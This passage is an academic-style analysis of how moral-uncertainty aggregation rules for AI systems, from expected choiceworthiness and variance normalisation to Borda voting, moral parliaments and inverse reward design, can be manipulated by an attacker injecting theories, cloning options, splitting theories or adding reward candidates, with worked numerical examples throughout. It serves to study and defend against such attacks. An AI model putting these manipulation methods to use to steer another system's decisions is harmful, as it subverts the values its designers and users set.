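Similarity discounting would stop the twelve copies by making them share a single credence of 0.01, which the trim removes. It might not work against twelve theories that rest on different principles but favour the same door. Capping the total credence available to any one submitter would work in both cases, if the system could identify the submitters.

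### Rescaling the theories

A system can also put every theory on a scale that the system chooses, instead of trimming or capping large scores. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed giving all theories the same best and worst scores. MacAskill and colleagues show that this can let a fanatical theory determine the decision when the best and worst scores are taken across all possible decisions. Their example is Sophie, who has 99 percent credence in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is 10 billion people living in agony, and 1 percent in a theory that sorts actions into permitted and absolutely forbidden. Matching the scales makes a lie as bad on the second theory as that agony is on the first. Sophie is then forbidden to lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even if her credence in the absolute theory falls to 0.000001 percent. An attacker could gain the same influence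 by submitting a theory with only two verdicts.

MacAskill and colleagues prefer to match the variance of the scores, which measures how widely they spread around their average. Each score v_i(a) becomes

(v_i(a) − μ_i) / σ_i

where μ_i is the theory's average score and σ_i is its standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The system then applies MEC to the results. The aim is to give theories with equal credence an "equal say". MacAskill and colleagues offer two arguments that this method achieves it. A theory that scores all options alike has no influence, and a theory's standard deviation measures how far it is from such indifference. Equal variances also mean that a small increase in any theory's credence is worth the same amount, as that theory measures it, when nothing is known about the other credences.

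The method changes FROBO's decision from the right room to the left. Utilitarianism's scores of −1 for the left room and −2 for the right become +1 and −1, while deontology's −10,000 and −1,000 become −1 and +1. Weighted by credence, the totals are 0.98 for left and −0.98 for right. Multiplying an injected theory's scores by a million would not change the result, because its standard deviation would grow by the same factor. With only two options, every theory that scores them differently ends up with +1 and −1, so the rule becomes a majority vote weighted by credence.

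In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) argues against normalisation because it avoids fanaticism only by making MEC insensitive to differences in stakes. For example, someone might be evenly divided between Peter Singer's demanding view of what affluent people owe to the poor and Dudeism, a religion modelled on a film character, whose main teaching is to take it easy. Intuitively, this person should put far more money and effort into helping others than into bowling, since much more is at stake if Singer is right. But after normalisation, Dudeism counts for just as much as Singer's view.

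Defenders of variance normalisation can reply that MacAskill and colleagues recommend it only for theories that cannot be compared. If there is no fact about whether more is at stake on one theory than on another, normalising discards no information about their relative stakes. This reply answers part of Baker's objection, but it doesn't help a system under attack. An attacker can make a theory comparable by stating its stakes in lives, as Pascal's mugger does, and the theory then enters the plain MEC sum with those stakes intact. To prevent this, the designer would have to normalise comparable theories as well, and Baker's objection would then apply in full.

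Another possible reply is to compute the variance over many decisions instead of one. A theory can then count for more in the decisions it treats as important and less in those it treats as trivial. Dudeism would still have as much influence overall as Singer's view, and the change would give an attacker a new opening. Suppose a system faces 10,000 equally common decisions, each between two actions. Utilitarianism separates the actions equally in all of them, so its normalised scores are always +1 and −1. An attacker injects a theory that is indifferent in 9,999 decisions and favours one action in the decision the attacker is targeting. Because the theory's average variance is tiny, normalisation stretches its scores in that decision to +100 and −100. At a credence of 0.01, it adds 1 point to the action it favours and subtracts 1 from the other. Utilitarianism can shift each total by only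 0.99 in the opposite direction, so the injected theory determines the choice.

MacAskill and colleagues also offer a more general defence, using the example of Doug, who is 99 percent confident in utilitarianism and 1 percent confident that lying is absolutely wrong. Doug can save ten lives with a lie. If absolute wrongness counts as minus infinity, MEC would forbid the lie if this were the only infinite value involved. But Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which failing to save the ten is infinitely wrong, so the sum is undefined and MEC gives no answer. An attacker who only wanted to paralyse a system could therefore submit two opposed infinite theories. MacAskill and colleagues mainly reply that the same problem arises with uncertainty about ordinary facts, so whatever solves it there will probably solve it for morality.

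Baker doubts that the solutions carry over. Bounding value fails because, as Beckstead and Thomas argued, total utilitarianism has no upper limit. Dropping theories known to be false doesn't work either. Baker considers "amplifications", which copy a theory's verdicts and reasons but multiply its stakes. The usual grounds for rejecting a mugger's story about magical powers are that lying explains the evidence better, but these grounds don't apply to an amplified theory, which explains everything the original does.

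MacAskill and colleagues suggest spreading credence over different ways of scaling utilitarianism against the absolute theory. On one of these scalings, saving lives matters as much as lying does under the absolute theory. Doug may then lie as long as this version has at least a ninety-ninth of the absolute theory's credence. The suggestion works for someone who is sincerely uncertain, but an attacker could respond by amplifying the absolute theory further.

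Baker leaves open the possibility that a single, non-fanatical decision theory is correct and binds even people who doubt it. Such people would then have no reason to hedge between that theory and MEC, and so no hedging would allow fanaticism to return. This claim about human rationality needs a good deal of argument. In a machine, however, the designer can fix the decision rule in the program, where an attacker who only submits theories cannot change it.

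### Agents trained to weigh theories

In 2021, Ecoffet and Lehman presented tests of variance normalisation and a rival rule in learning agents. The agents moved around small grid worlds where a runaway trolley threatened people on the tracks. Each moral theory had its own learned estimate of the total score each action would eventually lead to, and a voting rule turned these estimates into a decision.

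The paper's rival rule, Nash voting, gives every theory the same budget of votes to use over an episode. At each step, a separate learner acting for each theory casts votes for or against each available action, the system weights the votes by credence, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. A theory that assigns enormous stakes gets no extra votes, so an attacker gains nothing by inflating scores. But the rule was also insensitive to real stakes. In the classic trolley problem, an agent can divert the trolley from a group of people towards one bystander. The theory with more credence won however many people were in the group, because both learners used their whole budgets every time. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row, without knowing how serious the second would be, the learners began to save votes for the second.

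Agents trained with Nash voting also failed to compromise. In a variant with three options, the agent could push a large man onto the track (−1 for utilitarianism, −4 for deontology), divert the trolley towards two people (−2 and −1), or do nothing (−X and 0, where X is the number of people in the trolley's path). Apart from minor artefacts, the Nash voting agents always pushed the man or did nothing. Agents using variance voting, with the variance averaged over the situations they encountered, diverted the trolley when the credences were fairly close, and did so more often as X grew.

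Variance voting had a different weakness. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option, which scored −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology. Neither theory ever favoured it, yet its presence made agents do nothing in many cases where they would otherwise have diverted the trolley. For example, when ten people are in danger, diverting the trolley scores −1 on both theories, and doing nothing scores −10 for utilitarianism and 0 for deontology. Without the doomsday option, utilitarianism wins at any credence above 0.5. With it, utilitarianism needs a credence of about 0.77, because doomsday accounts for most of the variance in the utilitarian scores and so shrinks the normalised difference between the other two options. Nash voting was immune to this problem.

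Ecoffet and Lehman also show how to train an agent under many different credences, so that its operator can change them later without retraining. This helps a designer who learns something new about ethics, but it also lets anyone who can alter the credences change the agent's behaviour immediately.

Later projects have moved from grid worlds to language models. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) proposes combining models built on different ethical theories and discusses MEC as a way to do so. *MoralReason* (2025) trained separate versions of a language model to reason from one framework each. Training shifted the model towards utilitarianism and deontology as intended, but had little effect for virtue ethics, which the untrained model already favoured (0.586, against 0.207 for each of the others). Models like these could each represent one theory in a system that combines several.

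*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) pools moral judgments from several language models. Each judgment is a number from 0 to 1, which caps the stakes, and the method gives more weight to models it estimates to be more reliable. It then adjusts models whose judgments persistently differ from the consensus. If enough models were compromised to shape the consensus, the method could presumably adjust the uncompromised ones instead.

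Szabo and Modgil returned to the FROBO example, this time letting credences depend on the circumstances and differ between actions. They show that MEC can then reject the option that every theory ranks highest. In their example, one version of utilitarianism scores the left room at 1 and the right at 0, and another scores them at 4 and 3, so both favour the left. The adjusted credences in the two versions are 0.6 and 0.4 for the left room, but 0.13 and 0.87 for the right. The weighted totals are 2.2 for the left and 2.61 for the right, so the robot goes right.

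Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and don't regard it as necessarily a fault. They also prove that, under both of their adjustment methods, for any credences strictly between 0 and 1, some set of circumstances will produce them. An attacker with full control over what the robot believes about its situation would therefore not need to inject a theory.

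### What the caps cost

Each rule that stops an injected theory also discards some honest warnings. In Susan's medical decision, MEC chose the compromise. If her credence that chimpanzee welfare has no value rises from 0.5 to 0.51, the median follows that view alone and selects option A, which is extremely wrong on the other view, held at 0.49. The median would still select A if it were a million times worse on the other view. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that this "may seem a steep price" and suggest moderate trimming as a compromise, but they don't say how much.

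Trimming moves the problem to a lower credence. At k = 0.10, a system otherwise committed to one theory will disregard a 10 percent credence that it is about to do something monstrous. Capping the scores still counts that credence but obscures how serious the wrong would be. In Baker's example, a theory with credence 0.49 favours an action by 100,000 points, and another with credence 0.51 favours the alternative by 10,000. A smooth cap at 100 turns both gaps into 100, so the system follows the second theory by 51 to 49, even though ten times as much is at stake according to the first.

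All of these rules treat a sincere minority view and an injected one alike if the two have the same credence and scores. To give weight to the sincere view and ignore the injected one, the system would need to know where each came from.

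## Moral theories as voters: cloned options and split theories

Trimming, capping and normalising all work on the scores that theories assign to actions, and an attacker who writes a theory also writes its scores. A system can instead use only each theory's ranking of the actions. It treats the theories as voters, weights each vote by credence and picks the winner. This needs no comparison of stakes across theories. Scoring an action at 10^40 gives a theory no more influence than scoring it at 10, as long as the action ranks first either way. But the result also depends on which options are on the ballot and what counts as a single voter, and an attacker may be able to change either.

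### Ranking actions instead of scoring them

The analogy comes from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. MacAskill and colleagues apply it to moral theories that rank actions but don't specify how far apart they are. Kant's ethics, as they read it, ranks murder as worse than lying and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but doesn't specify how much worse, so MEC has no numbers to multiply by the theory's probability.

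Their example is Julia, a judge who is very confident that a murder defendant is innocent. A crowd outside will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. She has 35 percent credence in a form of utilitarianism that ranks conviction first, a retrial second and acquittal last. She has 34 percent in common-sense morality (retrial, acquittal, conviction) and 31 percent in a deontological theory (acquittal, retrial, conviction). If she followed the theory she finds most credible, she would convict him, but the other two theories, which together have 65 percent of her credence, rank conviction last. All three theories rank a retrial first or second.

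The Borda rule uses each theory's whole ranking. An option gets one point from a theory for each option ranked below it. The system multiplies those points by its credence in the theory and adds up the results across theories. A retrial scores 1.34, acquittal 0.96 and conviction 0.70. (The full rule also subtracts a point for each option ranked higher, which matters only when a theory has ties.) MacAskill and colleagues use the Borda rule as their default for theories that only rank options, partly because raising the credence in a theory never makes the result worse by that theory's standards.

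### Adding options to change the winner

Suppose a system has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that ranks A over B and 0.4 in one that ranks B over A. The Borda rule picks A. An attacker now adds B′, a slightly worse version of B that both theories rank just below it. No theory would ever choose B′, yet adding it makes B win:

| Option | Score before | Score with B′ added |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1.2 |
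| B | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| B′ | – | 0.4 |

The theory that favours B now ranks B′ between B and A, so it gives B two points more than A. The theory that favours A still gives A only one point more than B.

More decoys can overturn larger majorities. If the credence in the theory favouring A is p, then B wins with n decoys as soon as n + 1 is greater than p/(1 − p). The firefighting robot, for example, has only one percent credence in the theory that favours the right room. An attacker could add 99 options, such as entering the right room after a delay of one hundredth of a second, two hundredths and so on. Both theories rank each delay slightly below going in at once. The right room then scores 99.01 and the left 99.00, so a theory with one percent credence determines the choice, even though the rule ignores the scores that theory assigns. With m options, the Borda rule lets a theory separate any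 two by at most m − 1 points, and anyone who can add options can raise that limit. Reward models trained on human comparisons can behave in a similar way when their data contain near-duplicate answers.

Exact duplicates can have the opposite effect and harm the option they copy. The philosopher Graham Oddie raised this objection with a trolley case. An onlooker can do nothing, flip a switch that diverts the trolley towards one person, or push a large man in front of it. The credences are 40 percent in utilitarianism, which ranks the options flip, push, nothing; 30 percent in a simple Kantianism, which ranks doing nothing first and ties the other two; and 30 percent in a subtler Kantianism, which ranks them nothing, flip, push. Under the full rule, flipping the switch beats doing nothing by 0.5 to 0.4. If the switch can be flipped left or right, with no moral difference between the two, doing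 nothing wins by 0.6 to 0.5.

MacAskill and colleagues answer that each option should have a size, with the sizes adding up to 1. An option's score from a theory is then the total size of the options the theory ranks below it minus the total size of those it ranks above it. If flipping the switch has a size of one third and is split into flipping it left and flipping it right, each gets a sixth, and the scores don't change.

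They demonstrate this only for duplicates that every theory ranks as equal. A decoy that is slightly worse than the original still works. For example, if A has size one half and B and B′ have a quarter each, B scores 0.15 and A scores 0.10. But the sizes limit the damage. If B and its decoys share one half, they cannot overturn a credence of 0.75 or more in the theory that favours A, so the firefighting robot would go left however many delays the attacker listed.

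Even this protection works only if the system recognises that B′ is a version of B. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, distinguishes dividing an option in two from adding a duplicate alongside it. When a duplicate is added, the original keeps its size and the duplicate adds its own, so the pair has more weight than the original had alone. An attacker would present B′ as a new option, and if A, B and B′ each have a size of one third, B wins as easily as under the plain rule.

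Gustafsson criticises variance normalisation, which has the same weakness. MacAskill and colleagues give an example with four options in which two theories each have a variance of 54. Duplicating one option raises the variances to 59.2 and 66.2, so normalisation shrinks the second theory's scores more and reduces its influence. An attacker could therefore weaken a theory by duplicating an option that it scores extremely high or low.

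### Rules that ignore clones

The Borda rule lacks a property that election theorists call independence of clones. Nicolaus Tideman introduced it in 1987, and *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) restates it for pairs of options. Two options are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other, as both theories do with B and B′. A rule is independent of clones if removing one of the pair never changes whether any option outside the pair wins, or whether the winner comes from the pair.

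Three well-known rules have this property. Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places. Ranked Pairs accepts head-to-head results one at a time, starting with the largest margin, and skips any that would create a cycle. Schulze's rule compares chains of head-to-head victories by their weakest victory. All three would send the robot to the left room regardless of the added delays.

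MacAskill and colleagues reject all three for other reasons. They exclude instant runoff because ranking an option lower can make it win. Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule always elect an option that beats every other one head to head, if there is one, and rules with this property can respond perversely to new evidence. In one of their examples, a military commander is choosing among four plans and divides her credence among five theories. When her credence in one theory rises from 1/16 to 1/4, the winning plan changes from D to B, although that theory ranks D above B. An attacker who wanted B could therefore supply evidence for a theory that opposes it, and a reviewer who asked which plan the evidence supported would be misled.

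A system designer might also want a voting rule under which voters gain little by misreporting their preferences. MacAskill and colleagues set this concern aside because a theory cannot misreport its own ranking. But an attacker who writes a theory can choose the ranking that does the most damage. Suppose 0.52 of a system's credence is in a theory that ranks A, B, C and 0.48 in one that ranks B, A, C. An attacker who wants B to win injects a theory with a credence of 0.03. If it ranks B, A, C, then A still wins under the Borda rule by about 0.01. If it ranks B, C, A, then B wins by about 0.02, because putting A below C lowers A's score and C has too little support to win.

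### Clones that are only nearly identical

Independence of clones applies only if every voter ranks the two options next to each other, so a single voter who puts another option between them removes the guarantee. Delemazure therefore measures how close a pair is to being clones, either by the proportion of voters who separate them or by the average number of swaps per ranking needed to make them adjacent.

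Most of the theoretical results are negative. Every rule that follows the majority when there are two options fails a strict version of independence, which requires that removing either near clone leaves the result unchanged, however close the pair is. A weaker version requires only that one of the two can be removed without changing the result. With four or more options, instant runoff, Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule all fail this version too, and nobody knows whether any sensible rule passes with four. With three options and no tie for first place, Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule always pass, and instant runoff passes if no more than a third of the voters separate the pair.

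In one of Delemazure's constructions, an instant-runoff election has 401 voters, and all but four rank options a and b next to each other. The first-place votes are 101 each for a and b, 100 for c and 99 for d, so d goes out first and a eventually wins. Without b on the ballot, c goes out first, its votes pass to d, and d beats a by 201 to 200. A supporter of a could therefore win by adding b, even though the rule is supposed to ignore clones. When the voters are moral theories, a theory with a credence of one percent could separate the pair in the same way, and the attacker might inject that theory too. The attack works only if the contest is almost even and the attacker knows the other rankings in detail.

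Results from real votes are more reassuring. Delemazure examined 1,070 local elections in Scotland, 48 figure-skating competitions and 2,581 small juries. In each jury, five people ranked four statements that a language model had written from the same five opinions. At least one pair of perfect clones appeared in 36.5 percent of the juries, compared with 17.3 percent for random rankings. The table shows how often each rule passed the strict test for near clones separated by at most a fifth of the voters. Plurality elects the option that the most voters rank first.

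| Rule | Jury statements | Scottish elections |
|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 85% | 94% |
| Ranked Pairs | 83% | 94% |
| Borda | 71% | 84% |
| Plurality | 73% | 84% |

In figure skating, which usually has a clear winner, every rule passed every time. So clone-proof rules keep much of their advantage when the clones are imperfect. But these percentages are for ordinary ballots, and an attacker would look for the cases where the rules fail.

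### Splitting a theory to defeat it

A designer could avoid the decoy problem by following only the theory with the highest credence, a rule called My Favourite Theory. Adding B′ then doesn't change the system's choice, because the favourite theory still ranks another option first. But the choice now depends on what the system counts as one theory.

Suppose three theories have credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and recommend A, B and C respectively. An attacker who wants B can get it by dividing the leading theory, pointing out that it comes in two versions that differ on some minor question. If the system gives each version 0.20, the theory with 0.35 now has the highest credence and the system chooses B, even though the total credence behind A is still 0.40. Dividing the theory that supports B would not help the attacker. If both theories were divided, the theory with 0.25 would lead and the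 system would choose C.

Gustafsson and Torpman (2014), in *In defence of my favourite theory*, argue that the rule gives consistent choices over time without comparing stakes across theories. They count two theories as one only if the decision-maker is certain never to face a situation where the two recommend different things.

The test isn't arbitrary, but it divides theories very finely. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Tracy choosing between a larger total benefit and a slightly smaller one that is shared more equally. She has 2 percent credence in utilitarianism, which favours the larger total. The rest is in prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, but she is unsure how much, so she has 1 percent credence in each of 98 versions. All 98 favour the more equal option, but they count as separate theories because they disagree in a few rare cases. Utilitarianism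 is then her favourite theory, so she has to choose the larger total, even though she is 98 percent sure that this is wrong.

Gustafsson replied in 2022 that this objection must rest on one of two assumptions. The first is that people should do whatever is most likely to be right, a rule that has problems with consistency over time. The second is that the 98 versions belong together, but then there is a non-arbitrary way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. Gustafsson adds that a theory that needs an arbitrary number may deserve a handicap.

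This reply might satisfy a sincere person, but it would not protect an AI system from an attacker. Under the fine-grained test, anyone can split a theory by describing one possible case in which two versions of it disagree. An attacker could hand control to a theory held at 2 percent, without raising its credence or its stakes, by splitting every rival into versions held at less than 2 percent each. A coarser test that grouped theories by overall similarity would be harder to exploit, but Gustafsson and Torpman do not provide one.

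My Favourite Option, the rule of choosing the option most likely to be right, would count the two halves of the leading theory together as long as they recommend the same option. The attacker can then split the option as well. If one half recommends one version of A and the other half recommends a slightly different version, each version gets 0.20, and B wins with 0.35.

Gustafsson eventually rejected My Favourite Theory, for a reason unrelated to splitting. Suppose you are evenly divided between two theories and about to read an argument that will raise your credence in one of them to 0.6. Whichever theory it favours, you will then choose between a risky option, worth 5 on the favoured theory and 1 on the other, and a safe option, worth 4 on both. Under My Favourite Theory, you always take the risky option. Before you read the argument, that plan is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on either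 theory, while always taking the safe option is worth 4. My Favourite Theory therefore has you follow a plan that is worse on both theories. My Favourite Option, the Borda rule and variance normalisation over the available options all have the same problem.

Gustafsson admits that it may seem unrealistic for the choice to depend on which way the argument went, and constructs a longer case without that feature. An attacker could create the simpler case by watching which theory gained credence and then presenting the matching choice. MEC avoids this trap if it keeps the exchange rates between theories fixed, and Gustafsson concludes that it may be the best approach even if those rates are arbitrary. A designer who uses MEC must again deal with inflated stakes.

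### Seats in a moral parliament

Unlike voting rules, a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom lets theories compromise. Newberry and Ord (2021) develop it in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its credence. The delegates bargain, trade votes and propose new options before they vote. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to make concessions.

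In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing dinner. Forty delegates represent a utilitarianism that counts only human welfare and favours pork pie. Thirty represent one that also counts vertebrates, ten represent one that counts all animals, and twenty represent a ban on pork. My Favourite Theory picks the pie, and My Favourite Option picks linguine with clams, the top choice of theories that together hold 50 percent of the credence. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on lentil curry, which no delegate strongly opposes.

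When seats follow credence, splitting a theory gains nothing in a simple vote. Newberry and Ord point out that utilitarianism has the same influence with 90 delegates as ten varieties of it have with nine each, provided they agree on the choice at hand. Inflating the stakes doesn't bring extra seats either. Cloned options are still a danger, because the delegates expect a lottery weighted by votes, while the parliament actually chooses the option with the most votes. Suppose 60 delegates support curry, 40 support the pie, and an attacker adds a second, almost identical curry. If the curry supporters split evenly, they see no reason to worry, since they believe that some curry still has a 60 percent chance. The pie then wins with 40 votes to 30 for each curry.

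A parliament that gave every theory one seat would be much easier to capture. Each of Kira's four theories would begin with a quarter of the seats, and three extra copies of the human-only view would give it four seats out of seven. In an election among people, the equivalent attack is voting under several false identities. Tying seats to credence prevents this only if copies add no credence to the view, and they do add credence when every theory on the list gets the same prior.

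Copies can also gain influence if they bargain separately. In John Nash's standard bargaining model, the parties settle on the agreement that maximises the product of their gains. Suppose two equally credible theories divide a budget. Each values only the share that goes to its own cause, x or 1 − x, and gets nothing if they fail to agree. The product x(1 − x) is largest when x is one half. If two clones replace the first theory and count as separate parties, the product becomes x²(1 − x), and the share for their cause rises to two thirds. With nine clones, it rises to 90 percent. Raising each party's gain to the power of its credence removes this advantage, because clones that split the original's credence have the same combined effect as the original.

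Near clones that bargain separately may do worse than a united party. Suppose an attacker splits a theory with 40 of 100 seats into two versions with 20 seats each, which disagree about a minor motion. A rival with 35 seats can support one version on that motion in return for its 20 votes on the main motion, giving the rival a majority of 55. If the 40 delegates had stayed united, the rival would have had no such disagreement to exploit.

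An attacker who controls the agenda might not need clones. Newberry and Ord concede that a parliament that takes decisions one at a time can cycle between options. Suppose there are three equally credible theories, and one ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. A majority then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Whoever sets the order of the votes can make any option win by holding the vote between the other two first. For example, if B faces C first, B wins and then loses to A.

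Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* already applies the idea to charitable giving. Its delegates divide money among projects, and each represents a worldview that combines moral theories with values and attitudes to risk. Users set the credences and choose among several decision procedures, and Rethink Priorities' *Navigating bioethical disagreements* invites them to create their own worldviews. Adding a worldview is harmless when the person who adds it also makes the decision. An organisation that accepted worldviews from outsiders would have to check who submitted each one and decide how much credence it deserved before giving it seats.

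## Inverse reward design: one bad candidate in a cautious robot's list

A robot can also infer which values its designer may have intended. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out that designers write a reward function with certain situations in mind and overlook others. In their example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward function does not penalise it, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive into it.

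Under inverse reward design, the robot treats Alice's reward function as evidence of what she wants. It infers a range of rewards she may have intended and picks a plan that is acceptable under all those it considers. This keeps it out of the lava, but it also lets a single bad candidate reward change the plan.

### How the robot infers what Alice meant

Each candidate reward is a set of weights w, one for each feature of a path, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. The path's score, written w·φ, is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. The robot assumes that Alice tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour, by her own standards, in the training environment she has in mind. Its credence in a candidate w is then proportional to

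P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

where P(w) is the prior, φ̃ holds the average features of the behaviour that Alice's written reward produces in training, and β is higher the better a designer the robot takes her to be. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written, which corrects for candidates that score every behaviour highly.

Suppose two candidates differ only in the weight of lava, which is −10 in one and 0 in the other. The training environment contains no lava, so the lava count is zero for every behaviour there. The exponentials and the values of Z are the same for both candidates, so their relative credence does not change from the prior. The robot learns that Alice prefers dirt to grass but remains uncertain about lava.

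Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising the expected reward would ignore this uncertainty, because it amounts to planning with the average weights. Their robot instead draws a finite set of candidates from the distribution and chooses the path ξ whose lowest score is highest:

ξ* = argmax_ξ min_w w·φ(ξ)

A stricter version takes the minimum separately at each step, so different candidates can set the score of different squares. For each dangerous terrain, it needs only one sampled candidate that penalises that terrain, whereas the first version needs a single candidate that penalises all of them. The stricter version was much more reliable in preliminary tests.

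The main experiment used a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava, 66.5 percent dirt and 28.5 percent grass. In the harder conditions the robot had no lava detector and saw each square as 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. Alice's reward was +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Robots using inverse reward design entered lava in fewer runs than robots that took her reward literally. All the methods did worse when the robot first had to classify each square as dirt, grass or target, since it could mistake lava for the target.

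### One candidate against ten

The weakness described here comes from the planning rule, not from any attempt to deceive the robots in Lavaland. The robots apply maximin to rewards. Szabo and colleagues proved that when the same rule is applied to moral theories, a theory can take over the decision at any credence.

Suppose ten candidates score plan A at evenly spaced values from 8 to 10, and all score plan B at 1. An attacker adds an eleventh that scores A at −100 and B at 1. The table gives all candidates equal weight, and the trimmed average leaves out the highest and lowest score for each plan.

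| Rule | Score of A before | Score of A after | Score of B | Choice after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 8 | −100 | 1 | B |
| Average | 9 | −0.9 | 1 | B |
| Trimmed average | 9 | 8.9 | 1 | A |
| Median | 9 | 8.9 | 1 | A |

The worst-case planner and the averaging planner both switch to B, but whether the averaging planner switches depends on how extreme the injected score is and how much credence the injected candidate has. With a score of −10, A's average would be 7.3 and the planner would still choose A. A score of −100 changes the choice only if the injected candidate has more than about 7.3 percent of the credence. The worst-case planner would switch for any injected score below 1, however little credence the candidate has.

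A second copy survives trimming and lowers the trimmed average to −2. Researchers in federated learning, where a server combines model updates from many devices, know this limit well. According to *KeTS* (2025), the number of values trimmed from each end should be at least the number of attackers, so the method works only while attackers are in the minority. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) reports a test in which two of the four contributors were malicious. Trimming one value from each end gave a prediction error of 84.03, the same as plain averaging. In the worked case, the median would withstand nine copies.

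Trimming also removes the protection that inverse reward design is meant to provide. If only one of ten sampled candidates penalises lava, a trimmed rule drops that candidate's score and sends the robot into the lava.

Other planners use milder forms of caution. In an example from *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot can take a shortcut over a tile whose reward is very uncertain. Its prior for that tile has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10, and it updates this prior before planning. Using the updated mean, it values the shortcut at 8.0 and the detour at 5.2. If it subtracts two updated standard deviations, the shortcut drops to 2.7 and the robot takes the detour. An attacker could exploit this rule without changing the mean. In the worked case, injecting two candidates that score A at −3 and 21 leaves A's mean at 9 but lowers its cautious score from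 7.7 to −0.9, below B's.

*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) blends the expected score with the average over the worst part of the distribution, and *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) applies the blend to rewards inferred from people's preferences. If the injected candidate has a credence of 0.01 and scores A at −100, the expected score of A is 7.9 and the average over the worst tenth of the credence is −2.8. An equal blend gives about 2.6, so the robot keeps A, but an injected score of −200 would bring the blend below zero.

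The worst-case rule also depends on what each candidate scores as zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered scoring the robot's initial state as zero under every candidate, so that the robot stays where it is when it is very uncertain. With that baseline, an attacker could immobilise the robot by adding one candidate that scores every movement below zero. In their preliminary tests, a baseline taken from the average features of training behaviour worked best.

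### Copies in a finite sample

Copying a candidate does not affect a planner that takes the worst case over a complete list, because the minimum stays the same. But a planner that draws a small sample is vulnerable to copies. Suppose a hand-written list has 1,000 equally weighted candidates, including one that an attacker injected, and the robot draws ten at random, with repeats allowed. The chance of drawing the injected candidate at least once is about 1 percent. If the attacker adds 99 copies, the chance rises to 61 percent.

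Copies can also make the robot reckless. If 20 of 100 candidates penalise lava, a sample of ten has an 89 percent chance of including at least one of them. If an attacker adds 900 copies of Alice's literal reward, which ignores lava, the chance falls to 18 percent. Similarity discounting would stop both attacks if the system recognised the copies.

Duplicates also affect Z(w), because the robot estimates it from a finite sample of rewards that Alice could have written. Suppose two candidates, u and v, have equal priors and β = 1. Both score the behaviour that Alice's reward produces at 1, but u also scores an alternative behaviour at 1, while v scores it at 0. If the sample contains one reward for each behaviour, the robot's credence in v is 0.59. If it contains nine copies of the reward that leads to the alternative, that credence rises to 0.70, although Alice has done nothing new. The copies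 make it look more surprising, if u is correct, that she did not choose the alternative.

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) studies the same problem in robots that predict which route a person will take. The usual model makes the probability of a route proportional to the exponential of its reward. If a left route and a right route are equally good, each has a probability of 0.5. Adding two more routes similar to the right one lowers the left route's probability to 0.25. In an online experiment, 47.5 percent of participants chose left when there was one good route on each side, and 41 percent did when there were three on the right. For the second case, the usual model predicted 23 percent. The paper's alternative, which divides each route's weight by the density of similar routes around it, predicted 47.5 percent.

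They also tried the method on a robot arm learning from people who moved it by hand. When the arm learned to keep a coffee mug away from a laptop, similarity discounting made its conclusions from a single demonstration more consistent across random samples of 10, 30 or 100 possible movements. It made no difference with 300 or 1,000. When the arm learned from all 12 participants at once, the discounted method was less consistent than the usual one. The duplicates in these tests are routes and movements, not reward hypotheses, so the results show an effect related to the attack but not the attack itself. Bobu and colleagues limit their claim to "practical rather than adversarial cases", since the method depends on having the right features to measure similarity.

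### What Alice's choices can rule out

The inference step by itself removes some injected candidates. Suppose Alice's reward sends the robot along dirt rather than over grass. With β = 1, a candidate that scores the dirt route at 1 and the grass route at 0 gives her choice a probability of 0.73. A candidate that scores dirt at −100 and grass at 0 gives it a probability of about 4 × 10^−44, so the robot will practically never sample that candidate. This works only because the robot samples candidates in proportion to their credence. If it took the worst case over every entry on a hand-written list, the candidate would still affect its decisions until somebody deleted it.

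A careful attacker would write a candidate that matches Alice's reward on dirt, grass and targets but scores gravel, which is missing from the training maps, at −100. This candidate has exactly the same likelihood as the honest one, so Alice's choices cannot distinguish them. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that such a tie is harmless in physics, because either theory can be used to make predictions. But a robot that meets gravel will act differently depending on which reward it follows.

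The gravel candidate does little further damage if the robot is already cautious enough to avoid gravel. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their planner avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, and would steer clear of a giant pot of gold. The attack is more useful when every route crosses something unfamiliar. If the lowest score from honest candidates is −10 for both gravel and ice, a single candidate that scores gravel at −11 and ice at 0 makes the robot cross the ice.

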